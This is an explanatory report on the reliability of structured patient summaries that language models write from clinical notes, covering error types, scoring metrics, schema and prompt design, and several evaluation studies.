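# Reliability of structured patient summaries that language models write from clinical notes

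## What a structured patient summary is, and how an entry can be wrong

A structured patient summary is a short account of a patient's health in fixed, named fields, such as a problem list, a medication list, allergies and test results. Hospitals increasingly use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to condense doctors' and nurses' free-text notes, and some of these tools fill in such fields. A summary is reliable to the extent that each field agrees with the notes. A field can contain a wrong value or one that no note supports, or it can be left empty when the notes contain the answer.

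### Notes, records and fields

The US government's page *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* defines an electronic health record as "a digital version of a patient's paper chart". It collects diagnoses, laboratory results, medications, images and notes, often from several hospitals and practices. Some entries are coded. The laboratory sends a potassium result, for instance, as a number with a unit and a date, which software can plot or use to trigger an alert. The rest is largely prose: admission notes, progress notes, consultations and discharge letters, where clinicians describe in their own words what they found, what they suspect and what they did. *United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI)*, the core data set for exchanging records in the United States, comes from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. It defines clinical notes as "narrative patient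 data" and lists them separately from its classes for allergies, medications, problems and laboratory tests.

The coded entries and the prose easily become inconsistent. A doctor who writes in a note that a drug has stopped may forget to take it off the coded medication list, and the reason for stopping it is often only in the note. So clinicians have to read the notes, and a patient with a long illness has many of them. In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) give this as a main reason for the interest in automatic summaries. Important facts are often buried in long entries that repeat one another, and the people who need them are short of time.

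A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. To produce a summary, the hospital's software gives the model the clinical notes, an instruction and a list of fields, and the model generates the text for each field. These notes are called the source notes, and a checker later compares the summary with them.

Extractive summaries copy sentences from the source, while abstractive summaries put its content into new words. Of the 20 studies in the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues that named their technique, 17 used abstractive methods and seven used extractive ones, with some using both. Filling in a field is usually abstractive, even when the entry is only two words long. A program that only copied drug names from "family doctor stopped lisinopril" would list lisinopril as a current medication. To fill in the list correctly,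 the program has to interpret the sentence, and it may misinterpret it.

One reason to use fields instead of a readable paragraph is that a human reader can find the same thing in the same place every time. The International Patient Summary, for example, is intended for a clinician who has to treat a patient unexpectedly, perhaps in another country. HL7, the organisation behind a widely used format for exchanging health records, publishes a guide to it. HL7's *Structure of the International Patient Summary* sets out sections for problems, allergies, medications, immunizations, diagnostic results, past procedures and other information, including what matters to the patient personally. HL7's *Design Conventions* lists 16 sections, of which three (problems, allergies and medications) are required. A definition like this, which fixes the fields and the values that each may take, is called a schema.

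The other reason is that prescribing software can compare a new prescription with a coded allergy, which is much harder to do reliably with a sentence in the middle of a letter. An earlier version of the guidance for GP Connect, a British service for sharing family doctors' records, describes coded allergies triggering automatic alerts and restrictions when somebody prescribes. It also required a receiving system to block prescribing while the record held a drug allergy that the system could not interpret. An entry in a field can therefore trigger an alert or restriction, or fail to trigger one, without anyone having read it, which makes a wrong entry more serious than the same mistake in a paragraph.

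AI summaries of patient charts are now fairly common in American hospitals, though the national figures do not separate out those with fixed fields. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the latest survey, which ran from April to October 2025, using answers from 2,203 hospitals weighted to represent the country. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI. Hospitals used AI to summarise charts for handovers between nurses (33%) and for patients moving between care settings (26%), and to write discharge summaries for patients (34%). The most common use, at 73%, was drafting clinical notes from recordings of visits, so a model may have written some of the notes that a summary tool works from. Generative AI inside the record system reached 61% of hospitals, up from 31.5% in the 2024 survey reported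 by Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. These are shares of hospitals, so a hospital that tries a tool on one ward counts as much as one that uses it for every patient.

### An invented note and a bad summary of it

The following note is invented, and so is the patient.

1. Emergency admission, 14 March 2026. Woman aged 71.
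2. Breathlessness and cough for four days. Denies chest pain.
3. Has high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes.
4. Potassium 5.9 mmol/L (high) on 13 March.
5. Family doctor stopped lisinopril that day because of the potassium.
6. Still takes amlodipine 5 mg once a day and metformin 500 mg twice a day.
7. Suspect pneumonia; awaiting chest X-ray.
8. Plan: repeat potassium today, choose antibiotic after X-ray.

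Lisinopril is a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium, and too much potassium can disturb heart rhythm. The note contains nothing about allergies.

Suppose the schema has five fields: problems, current symptoms, current medications, latest potassium and allergies. The second column below is a flawed summary of the note, with one entry per row. The other two columns compare it with the note.

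| Field | Summary | Note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Pneumonia | Suspected, X-ray awaited | Distorted entry: a suspicion has become a diagnosis |
| Problems | High blood pressure | High blood pressure | Correct |
| Problems | (no entry) | Type 2 diabetes | Omission: an entry missing from the list |
| Current symptoms | Breathlessness | Breathlessness | Correct |
| Current symptoms | Cough | Cough | Correct |
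| Current symptoms | Chest pain | Patient denies chest pain | Distorted entry: a denial has become a symptom |
| Current medications | Lisinopril | Stopped on 13 March | Distorted entry: a past drug has become a current one |
| Current medications | Amlodipine 5 mg once a day | Amlodipine 5 mg once a day | Correct |
| Current medications | Metformin 500 mg twice a day | Metformin 500 mg twice a day | Correct |
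| Latest potassium | Not specified | 5.9 mmol/L on 13 March | False placeholder |
| Allergies | No known allergies | Nothing | Unsupported entry |

Someone who saw only the second column would struggle to tell the correct entries from the wrong ones, because every entry is plausible for a breathless 71-year-old woman. A careful doctor might guess from the metformin that a diabetes diagnosis is missing, but could probably find little else wrong from the summary alone.

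The errors also make each other worse. Because the summary lists lisinopril as a current drug, a doctor on the ward may well prescribe it again, and the potassium result, which would have been a reason not to, is missing from the summary. Similarly, penicillins are a common choice for pneumonia, and the summary adds two things that are not in the note, a statement that the patient has no known allergies and a diagnosis that seems to make waiting for the X-ray unnecessary.

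### Four outcomes, and two errors that complicate them

A field that takes a single value, such as the latest potassium, has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the source notes contain a value and whether the summary gives a value or a placeholder. A placeholder is text such as "not specified", "unknown" or "none" written in place of a value.

| | The summary gives a value | The summary has a placeholder |
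|---|---|---|
| The notes hold a value | Correct entry, if the two values match ("5.9 mmol/L on 13 March") | False placeholder (potassium "not specified") |
| The notes hold no value | Unsupported entry ("no known allergies") | Justified placeholder (allergies "not specified", which the summary should have had) |

A recorded denial counts as a value. If the patient had told the admitting doctor that she had no allergies, and the doctor had written it down, "no known allergies" would have been the correct entry and "not specified" a false placeholder. This is negation, where a note records that something is absent, as opposed to silence, where no note mentions it. "No known allergies" is correct in the first case and made up in the second, so the entry can only be verified against the notes.

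The table's top left cell, where the notes and the summary both hold a value, does not show whether the values agree. A distorted entry has a source in the notes but does not report it accurately. A dose, a side of the body or a date can be wrong. In the invented summary, the numbers are all correct, but words that qualify the facts ("suspect", "denies", "stopped") are missing. Distorted entries are hard for a reviewer to catch because a quick search of the notes, for "lisinopril" for example, finds the term and seems to confirm the entry.

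Reviewers may classify these errors differently. A stricter reviewer could reasonably argue that nothing in the note supports chest pain or current use of lisinopril, so both entries are unsupported, or what are popularly called hallucinations. Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for summaries of the same quality because one counts distorted entries as hallucinations and the other does not.

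An item missing from a list is harder to notice than a false placeholder. The problem list in the invented summary leaves out the diabetes, but it still has two entries, so no placeholder appears. Both errors are omissions, because the summary lacks something relevant that the notes contain. A doctor who reads "potassium: not specified" for a patient with high potassium at least knows what is missing and can look it up. A shortened list looks the same as a complete one, so somebody has to read the source notes to find the gap, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

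### What an empty allergy field can mean

An allergies section that is empty, or contains only a dash or the word "none", could have three different causes.

If the notes record that the patient denied having any allergies, an empty allergy field leaves out that information. The likely mistake is to conclude that nobody asked. This usually does little harm, because the doctor asks again. But if the patient is unconscious, there may be nobody to ask, and the doctor may then avoid a drug that would have been the best choice.

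Or the notes may not mention allergies at all, as in the invented note. Concluding that the patient has none is the more dangerous mistake, because it can lead to someone being given penicillin who reacts badly to it. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, the part of HL7's standard that deals with allergies, distinguishes an affirmative statement of no known allergies from leaving allergies out of a document, and from reporting that nobody reviewed them. Health-record standards have separate codes for such cases, and a provider following the GP Connect guidance had to return "Information not available" for a record with no allergy entries and no explicit statement that the patient had none.

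In the third situation, the allergy is in the record, but the model never received the relevant note. For example, the software may have passed on only the notes from the present stay, while the reaction to penicillin is in a clinic letter from six years ago. "Not specified" is then accurate only for the text the model received. The reader is likely to assume that the whole chart was searched and see no reason to search it again. Nothing in the summary would correct that assumption unless it listed the notes that went into it.

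Many tests also miss this last case. Evaluators who compare the summary only with the notes that the model received will score the placeholder as justified, because those notes do support it. To catch the error, they would have to compare the summary with the full record. Prescribing software will not issue an allergy alert in any of the three situations, because an alert depends on a coded substance that matches the prescription, and the field contains no substance.

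### Counting the errors

Studies of these tools mostly report a few standard measures. Each measure needs a reference standard, the set of correct answers that human annotators have drawn up from the notes. For the invented note and the five fields, the reference standard has eight values: suspected pneumonia, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, breathlessness, cough, amlodipine, metformin and the potassium result. The flawed summary has nine entries that give a value (the potassium placeholder gives none), and five of the nine are correct.

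Precision is the share of the summary's entries that are correct, here 5 out of 9, or 0.56. Distorted and unsupported entries lower it.

Recall is the share of values in the reference standard that the summary gets right, here 5 out of 8, or 0.63. The missing diabetes, the false placeholder and the distorted pneumonia all lower recall. The pneumonia entry does so because its correct version does not appear in the summary.

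F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.59.

These figures depend on how strictly the scorer matches entries. If the scorer accepts "pneumonia" as a match for "suspected pneumonia", precision rises to 0.67, recall to 0.75 and F1 to 0.71 for the same summary. F1 also gives every entry the same weight, so a missing cough would lower it as much as the missing potassium does. The figures also depend heavily on how the scorer counts justified placeholders. If a test has 100 fields and the notes contain no information for 80 of them, a program that always printed "not specified" would be right on 80% of the fields but have a recall of zero.

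Cohen's kappa measures how far two people who judge the same entries agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two clinicians mark the nine entries as right or wrong and differ only over pneumonia, which one of them accepts, they agree on 8 of 9 entries, or 89%. Since one marks five entries as right and the other six, they would agree on about 52% by chance, and kappa is 0.77. Most researchers would call that good agreement, but the clinicians could still both be wrong about an entry. They also judged only the entries in the summary, so they had no reason to notice that diabetes was missing.

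## How the output format and the prompt produce placeholders and invented values

The developers of a summary tool define the schema, write the instruction and choose which notes the model receives. All three choices affect how often the model invents a value and how often it writes "not specified" for a value that is in the notes. A choice that reduces one error can easily increase the other.

### How a model fills in a form

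A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the instruction, the notes and the text so far. The software then picks one token, often the most probable, and adds it to the text. Each token influences the ones that follow, and the model does not go back to correct earlier tokens.

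Summary tools commonly have the model write JSON, a text format that puts each field's name in quotation marks, followed by its value. Other software can read JSON only if every comma, bracket and quotation mark is in place, and small models often misplace one. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) gave 105 hospital notes to seven models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and tested JSON and two similar formats, XML and YAML. When the prompt asked for one category of information, such as medications, a standard program could read 94% to 100% of the JSON outputs, depending on the model. When the prompt asked for anything medically relevant, the program could read 60% to 100% of the JSON outputs and 23% to 52% of the YAML outputs. Typical faults were a missing quotation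 mark around a blood pressure such as 128/68 and endlessly repeated text.

Neveditsin and colleagues did not check the content of the outputs, so a model with a perfect score could still have got every dose wrong. But unreadable output can also cause content errors. If a tool leaves every field blank when it cannot read the output, a single missing quotation mark produces a whole page of false placeholders.

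Constrained decoding prevents the misplaced punctuation. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into rules about which tokens may come next. After every token, it sets the probability of all disallowed continuations to zero, so the model can only continue in a valid way. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a feature that does this and promised that in strict mode the output will match the schema developers supply, though the promise covers only the structure. OpenAI's guide *Structured outputs* recommends the feature to developers who want the model's answer to a user in a fixed structure.

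### A required field with nothing to put in it

The invented note about the 71-year-old woman gives a potassium of 5.9 mmol/L and contains nothing about allergies. Here is a schema with a field for each:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "latest_potassium": { "type": "string" },
    "allergies": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["latest_potassium", "allergies"],
  "additionalProperties": false
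}
```

"String" means text in JSON. Both fields are required, and neither may be null, the JSON value for "nothing here". The last setting forbids extra fields, so the model has nowhere to add a remark.

When the model reaches the allergies field, the rules make it write the field's name and a colon. Suppose it then gives null a probability of 70% and an opening quotation mark 25%. Null would break the schema, so the software sets its probability to zero and the model opens a quotation. Almost any text is then valid until the closing quotation mark. The model continues with whatever is likely to follow the word "allergies" in a medical document, and "no known allergies" is a very common phrase in medical records. It might also write "not specified" or leave the text empty, and the constraint does not influence which of these it writes.

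| Potassium | Allergies | Valid format? | Compared with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5.9 mmol/L on 13 March" | "not specified" | Yes | Both correct |
| "not specified" | "not specified" | Yes | False placeholder for potassium |
| "5.9 mmol/L on 13 March" | "no known allergies" | Yes | Unsupported entry for allergies |
| "4.1 mmol/L on 13 March" | "penicillin" | Yes | Distorted potassium, unsupported allergy |
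| "5.9 mmol/L on 13 March" | null | No | Nothing wrong |

Only an output that agrees with the note fails the format check. A stricter schema could require a number followed by "mmol/L", but 4.1 mmol/L and 5.9 mmol/L would both pass.

The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, warns in its documentation that making every field required "forces the model to hallucinate values for missing data". This is true of a field that accepts only a number, or only "mild", "moderate" or "severe", because the model has no way to write that the data is missing. It is slightly overstated for a text field, where the model can write "not specified".

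A team testing GPT-5.2 described an example in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. They gave the model an invoice schema and an empty input, and told it to leave all fields at their defaults if there was nothing meaningful to extract. The model returned invented values. The team saw this in OpenAI's web interface but could not reproduce it when they called the model from their own software, so the report is only anecdotal. Another participant suggested a schema that allowed either an invoice or a short "insufficient_info" reply, so that the model could decline the whole task before it began to fill in fields.

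### Nullable fields, status fields and quotations

The simplest remedy is to let the field be null. When OpenAI launched strict mode, Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs* that developers had to list every field as required. A required field can still be null if its type is "text or null". However, allowing null does not guarantee that the model will use it. In another forum thread, *Assign null when information not available in structured outputs*, one participant recommends this type and another replies that the model still fails to return null.

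The model can leave out an optional field but must include a nullable one, even if its value is null. In dottxt's example of a business contacts database, an optional nickname may be absent, while a nullable middle name is always present and is null if the source text does not give one. If a program treats the two alike, it cannot distinguish a value that was never requested from one that was requested but not found. For most of a record, dottxt recommends required core fields with optional extras. That seems reasonable for sales data, but in a patient summary a missing field gives the doctor no sign that information is absent, so a visible null is probably safer for anything that affects treatment.

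Null can still be ambiguous. If the allergy field accepts only the names of substances, null can mean either that the patient denied having allergies or that the notes don't mention them. A separate status field removes the ambiguity, because the model has to choose between "recorded", "recorded as absent" and "not mentioned" before it lists any substances. The model may choose wrongly, but a reviewer can see which status it chose and check it against the notes.

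The third remedy is to require a quotation from the notes with each value. Software can then search the notes for the exact quotation and flag any entry whose quotation is missing. The order of the fields probably matters. A quotation that comes first is part of the text from which the model generates the value, but if the value comes first, the model only has to find words that seem to fit it. Even a genuine quotation may not support its entry, as with the stopped lisinopril in the invented note. Quotations are also little help against false placeholders, because the model has nothing to quote when it reports that information is missing, so somebody still has to search the notes to check.

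### Instructions that favour silence

Developers usually try to prevent invented values by adding an instruction such as "do not guess". *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) includes three complete prompts of this kind for extracting facts from discharge summaries. The first, in ordinary prose, includes the rule "When uncertain, prefer 'not_documented' over guessing" and adds that most notes will have many "not_documented" values and that this is correct. The second requires the model to find relevant text before it assigns a value, and to answer "not documented" if it finds none. The third is a questionnaire with a warning to use "no" sparingly.

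These are sensible precautions against unsupported entries, but they also make "not documented" the easiest answer. It is permitted for almost every field, it is right most of the time, and no instruction discourages it. With the evidence-first prompt, the model enters a placeholder when its search fails, so any fact it overlooks is wrongly recorded as "not documented".

The prompt probably matters most for facts that take some interpretation. Suppose a discharge summary records that a patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, tripled after a scan and recovered with fluids. A doctor would recognise acute kidney injury, although the term never appears in the note. Murin's prose prompt lets the model extract what a note "strongly implies", which would allow a "yes". The evidence-first prompt accepts only the note's actual text and forbids inferring what the answer "probably"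 is, so a model that reads it cautiously would answer "not documented".

It is hard to say how many false placeholders such instructions cause, because Murin's study has no comparison prompt that leaves the instructions out. A direct test would be to run the model on the same notes with and without the instruction and score both sets of output against a clinician's reading.

### Missing notes and copied examples

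A placeholder can also appear when the software never sent the model the relevant note, such as the old clinic letter about penicillin. Every model has a context limit, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. If a patient's notes exceed it, the software has to shorten them, and whatever it cuts can no longer appear in the summary.

Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, tested five models with context limits ranging from about 8,000 to a million tokens. To treat the models equally, they kept only admissions whose notes had at most 7,600 tokens, which reduced the sample from 47,006 admissions to 21,339. Their results therefore exclude more than half of the admissions, those with the longest notes. They also warn that cropping notes, as some earlier researchers did, may remove critical information.

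Larger input limits have made cropping less necessary, but many tools still use retrieval, which searches the record for text that seems relevant to a field and gives the model only what it finds. A search for "potassium" could miss a note that says "K 5.9", and the model would then write "not specified". In a hospital, the share of the record that reaches the model therefore matters as much as the model's accuracy.

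The prompt can also contain too much. Developers often include a worked example, a set of notes with a finished summary, to show the model what they want. Rodrigues and Lopes did this with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using one randomly chosen admission as the example for every patient. A clinician who read the summaries for three admissions found details with no basis in the notes, such as advice to follow a low-residue diet. Gemini added such details more often, and Rodrigues and Lopes suggest that its summaries may have included content from the example.

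They did not test that explanation, and their other results are mixed. With the example, Gemini's summaries shared more words with the real discharge summaries (31%, up from 23%), but its score on an automatic check of consistency with the notes fell from 65% to 57%. GPT-4's score on the same check rose slightly, from 51% to 53%. These results fit the idea that Gemini copied from the example, but the clinician rated its summaries no less correct with the example than without it. One clinician and three admissions are too few to settle the question, and both models are now old. Developers can easily detect such copying by giving the example patient a made-up drug name and diagnosis, then searching every summary for them.

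Another possible cause of the invented advice is the prompt, which listed fixed headings, including discharge medications and follow-up instructions. Rodrigues and Lopes point out that doctors typically decide these when they write the discharge summary, so the earlier notes often do not contain them. The model therefore had to fill in headings for which it had no source.

### The same notes with three prompts and two models

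Murin mainly tested how much the extracted values depend on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. The notes were discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large research database of anonymised records from an American hospital. The schema had 17 flags, such as acute kidney injury, living alone and home nursing ordered at discharge. Each flag could be "yes", "no" if the note explicitly ruled it out, or "not documented" if the note didn't mention it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, processed the same 1,500 notes with each of the three prompts. Murin turned off random sampling, so differences in output should come from the prompt or the model rather than chance.

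Murin then used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each pair of prompts agreed on each flag. Percent agreement would have looked high simply because most flags are "not documented" in most notes. The table gives the median kappa between prompts.

| | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate values | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| "No" and "not documented" merged | 0.81 | 0.91 |

When the models could choose among three values, the larger model was no more consistent than the smaller one. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", agreement rose for both models, but much more for the larger one. So answers to different prompts agreed fairly well on whether a finding was present, but much less on whether a note denied it or did not mention it. Murin relabelled the existing answers rather than rerunning the models, so a prompt that offered only two values might give different figures.

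A breakdown of the disagreements for the smaller model only, across 6,500 notes, is consistent with this. Of the 24,523 disagreements, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% between "yes" and "not documented", and 1.9% between "yes" and "no".

The 29.4%, about 7,200 cases, is the most relevant to false placeholders. In these cases the same model read the same note, but one prompt produced a finding and another produced a placeholder. The placeholder is false if the note documents the finding; otherwise, the "yes" is unsupported. Unless the note is ambiguous, one of the two answers must be wrong, but Murin had no human annotations to show which. The 68.6% also contains errors, either invented denials or recorded denials that the model missed. A missed denial is also a false placeholder, because the note documents a "no".

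Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts themselves. Murin meant all three to express the same schema, but some of their rules differ. For a patient who had delirium in hospital and no dementia, the prose prompt and the questionnaire require "no" for long-term cognitive impairment. The evidence-first prompt allows either "no" or "not documented", so two careful people following these instructions could also disagree.

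Murin stresses that agreement between prompts is not the same as accuracy, and the questionnaire's development illustrates this. In early runs, the questionnaire often differed from the other two prompts, for instance by giving "no" where they gave "not documented". GPT-5.4 then rewrote it as part of an automatic procedure, and the disagreements that the procedure targeted fell from 547 to 75. The rewriting brought the questionnaire closer to the other prompts, but nobody had checked the other prompts' answers against the notes.

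Billing codes provide a rough outside check. Of the 6,500 notes, 150 belonged to patients with a code for acute kidney injury, but none of the three prompts produced a "yes". For another 103, all three prompts produced a "yes", but the patient had no code. In these 253 cases, the prompts agreed with one another about whether the finding was present, but not with the codes. Some of these mismatches must be model errors, but others may come from coding errors or from facts that the coders found elsewhere in the record.

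The choice of model mattered even more than the wording of the prompt. With the same prompt, the median kappa between the two models was only 0.32 to 0.43, though it rose to about 0.7 when "no" and "not documented" were merged. Murin also had the models choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. Switching models changed the choice in nearly half of the notes. Switching prompts changed it in about one note in eight for the larger model and in a quarter to a third of notes for the smaller one. The smaller model also put 44% of its labels into catch-all categories such as "other", compared with 26% for the larger. "Other" works much like a placeholder, since it is always permitted and gives little information. A hospital therefore has good reason to repeat its tests when its supplier replaces the model, even if the prompt and the schema stay the same.

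A model can also report a normal finding when the note doesn't mention one. For mental status at discharge, the prompts agreed on 95% to 97% of notes, but where the evidence-first prompt produced "not documented", the questionnaire fairly often produced "intact". A reader would take "intact" to mean that someone had examined the patient.

Murin suggests using a separate field to ask whether the notes document an item, so that "no" is not confused with "not documented". This is the status field described above, which Murin did not test.

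### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Another popular remedy is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared it with direct answers for 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages, including classifying notes, extracting facts and answering questions. With reasoning, 82 of the 95 models scored worse. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 points out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3, while weaker models tended to lose proportionally more. No model gained more than 2.2 points.

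Wu and colleagues also had another model, OpenAI's o3, check the written reasoning of four models for hallucination, omission and incompleteness. Its instructions defined incompleteness to include "unresolved placeholders", such as "TBD", as well as text that broke off, missing fields and gaps in the argument. Incompleteness affected 96.8% of answers from Me-LLaMA, a medical model, and 0.5% or fewer from each of the other three, but the results do not count placeholders separately. The models in this part of the study were predicting deaths and making diagnoses, tasks with few fields to leave empty.

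The study is therefore weak evidence about false placeholders, and it predates current models, many of which reason before answering without being told to. It does suggest that "think step by step" is a poor default for reading notes. The loss was smaller when the reasoning included more of the medical concepts in the source text. This is only a correlation, but it gives some support to asking for quotations from the notes instead of free reasoning. A clinician who reviewed the errors noticed that models sometimes treated past conditions as current, the same mistake as listing the stopped lisinopril.

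### "No known" and "no information"

The International Patient Summary has codes for the distinction that Murin's models drew inconsistently. One code means that the patient has no known allergies. Another means, in HL7's definition, that "there is no information available regarding the subject's allergy conditions". Version 1.1.0 of HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* required one of these two kinds of entry whenever the allergies, medications or problems section had nothing to list. The current version, 2.0.1, also allows a section without a coded entry and has separate rules for empty sections.

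The rules for missing information differ by section. IHE's draft guide, *FHIR International Patient Summary*, compares HL7's version of the summary with the international standard behind it, ISO 27269. For vaccinations, the ISO standard requires the summary to state whether the patient is known to have had none or whether no information is available. For laboratory results, a missing section implies that there were no results relevant to the summary. If a model overlooks the potassium of 5.9 and the software then drops the empty results section, a doctor who knows the standard could conclude that there was no abnormal result to report. IHE therefore wants software to give a reason when results are unavailable, and lists the mismatch between HL7 and ISO as an open issue. Under HL7 Europe's general rules for the European version of the summary, software also omits any optional element for which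 it has no data.

A tool that writes "none" both when a patient denies having allergies and when the notes don't mention them loses information that later software cannot recover. Suppose a hospital converts the summary to the international format, which has separate codes for "no known allergies" and "no information". If the converter uses "no known allergies", the receiving hospital sees what looks like a clinician's finding, although perhaps nobody asked the patient. If it uses "no information", it discards a denial that a nurse may have recorded, and somebody has to ask again.

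This also limits the use of Murin's merged values. Merging "no" with "not documented" makes the answers more reproducible and does little harm to a researcher who only wants to count the patients with acute kidney injury. But for allergies, a merged value would be as ambiguous and unsafe as an empty field.

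## Form-filling tests scored against clinicians' annotations

Murin had no clinicians' annotations to show which answer was right when two prompts gave different ones. Research on case report forms can provide that kind of check. A case report form is a fixed list of items that medical researchers fill in for every patient in a study so they can compare patients. CL4Health's *Fill the Case Report Forms for patients with Dyspnea* (2025), which announces a competition in filling in such forms automatically, lists allergies, test results and whether a disease is chronic as typical items.

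*Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms* (Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini, 2025) includes a small example. The note describes a patient who became short of breath in bed at two in the morning. It gives a heart rate of 100, a blood oxygen level of 98% and a normal temperature, and mentions a penicillin allergy and several drugs, including metformin. The completed form has the heart rate and oxygen level, "yes" for a history of allergy, "no" for fever, and "not available" for creatinine, which the note does not mention. It also has "yes" for a history of diabetes, presumably because metformin is a diabetes drug, although the word "diabetes" is not in the note. A model told not to infer anything would probably wrongly enter "not available" for diabetes.

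A case report form is in effect a schema in which every field must be filled but "unknown" is always a valid answer. Once clinicians have filled in the form for a set of notes, a program can compare a model's answers with theirs field by field and count how often the model invents a value or writes "unknown" when the value is in the notes. To score a free-prose summary, someone would first have to decide which facts it should include.

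### The Turin notes

Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues built such a test from 290 notes written in the emergency department of San Giovanni Bosco Hospital in Turin (*Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, 2026). The notes include triage records, nursing notes and discharge summaries, and average 131 words. The form has 134 items relevant to breathlessness and loss of consciousness. Clinicians marked each passage that answered an item and chose a value from the item's list. Items with no marked passage count as "unknown".

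Most of each completed form is therefore empty, with "unknown" the right answer for 96.38% of the fields. A fifth of the notes have no filled field, and about a quarter of the items have no value in any note. The main measure is the share of fields filled in correctly, so a program that always wrote "unknown" would score 0.963. Kaczmarek and colleagues tested a small Llama 3 model, released by Meta in 2024, that scored lower, at 0.920.

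These shares are easier to picture as counts per note, which means multiplying them by 134.

| Clinicians' answer | Model's answer | Share of all fields | Fields per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | 1.57% | 2.1 |
| A value | "Unknown" or a different value | 2.05% | 2.7 |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | 90.42% | 121.2 |
| "Unknown" | A value | 5.96% | 8.0 |

An average note has values for about 4.9 fields. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 5.7 annotations per note, but that includes repeats.) The model gets 2.1 of the 4.9 right and also fills about eight fields that should be "unknown". It enters between 10 and 13 values per note, and only one in five or six matches the clinicians' annotations.

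The uncertainty comes from the 2.7 fields per note in the second row. Each is either a false placeholder or a wrong value, but the published results do not separate the two, so the number of false placeholders could be anywhere from zero to 2.7 per note. Separate counts would have been useful, since few tests are better suited to counting false placeholders.

In their abstract, Kaczmarek and colleagues warn that cautious behaviour favours "unknown" answers and needs correcting, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures. Even if all 2.7 fields were false placeholders, the model would have answered "unknown" for 92.5% of fields, compared with 96.4% for the clinicians. The model may have answered "unknown" too often for particular items, but overall it filled in far too many fields.

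### Why two averages rank the same model differently

Kaczmarek and colleagues report both micro-F1 and macro-F1. Micro-F1 pools all the fields. Because each field has exactly one answer, it equals the share of fields the model gets right. For macro-F1, they calculate F1 separately for each possible answer to an item and average the results equally, so "unknown" has no more weight than a rare "yes".

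In a hypothetical test, 100 notes are scored on a single item, chest pain, and the only possible answers are "yes" and "unknown". Four notes report chest pain and 96 do not mention it. One model writes "yes" for three of the four notes that report chest pain, but also for six that do not mention it. A more cautious model writes "yes" for only one note, which does report chest pain.

| | Always "unknown" | Eager model | Cautious model |
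|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| False placeholders | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| F1 for "unknown" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| F1 for "yes" | 0 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The program that always writes "unknown" has a higher micro-F1 than the eager model but a much lower macro-F1, because its F1 for "yes" is zero. The same thing happened in Turin, where always answering "unknown" scored a macro-F1 of 0.353 and the Llama model scored 0.548.

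Macro-F1 is therefore the better measure of whether a model can find anything, but it is a poor guide to safety because the eager and cautious models score almost the same, although one mostly invents symptoms and the other mostly misses them. The score for a rare answer can also depend on one or two notes. To know what its doctors will see, a hospital needs the figures in the first two rows of the table, which few of these studies report.

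### A larger corpus and a warning to be cautious

Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues (2026) have since published *eCREAM-MedCorpus*, which has 5,746 annotated notes from the same hospital and a 132-item form. These forms are even emptier. On the 857 test notes, always answering "unknown" gives a micro-F1 of 0.978 and a macro-F1 of 0.404. They tested two Google models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, with 12 prompt variants each. MedGemma had the best macro-F1, 0.702, but none of the 24 combinations had a higher micro-F1 than always answering "unknown".

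Gemma made far fewer errors when each request covered more items. When Labruna and colleagues asked it about one item at a time, it got 86.1% of fields right, or about 18 wrong per note. It got about seven wrong per note when each request covered a group of related items, and about four when one request covered all 132. Only about 2.9 fields per note have a value, so at least 15 of the 18 errors with single-item requests must be invented values. A model that reads a whole note to answer one question about heart failure may be more likely to report heart failure. Kaczmarek and colleagues also asked about one item at a time, which may explain part of the overfilling in Turin.

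Labruna and colleagues also compared answers with and without a warning to be very cautious and to assume "unknown" unless the note explicitly mentioned the item. Murin's study has no such comparison. Measured against the clinicians' annotations, the share of correct fields rose with the warning for both models, however many items each request contained. The largest gain was about 2.5 fewer wrong fields per note, for Gemma with one item per request. Macro-F1 rose by up to 0.009 and never fell by more than 0.001.

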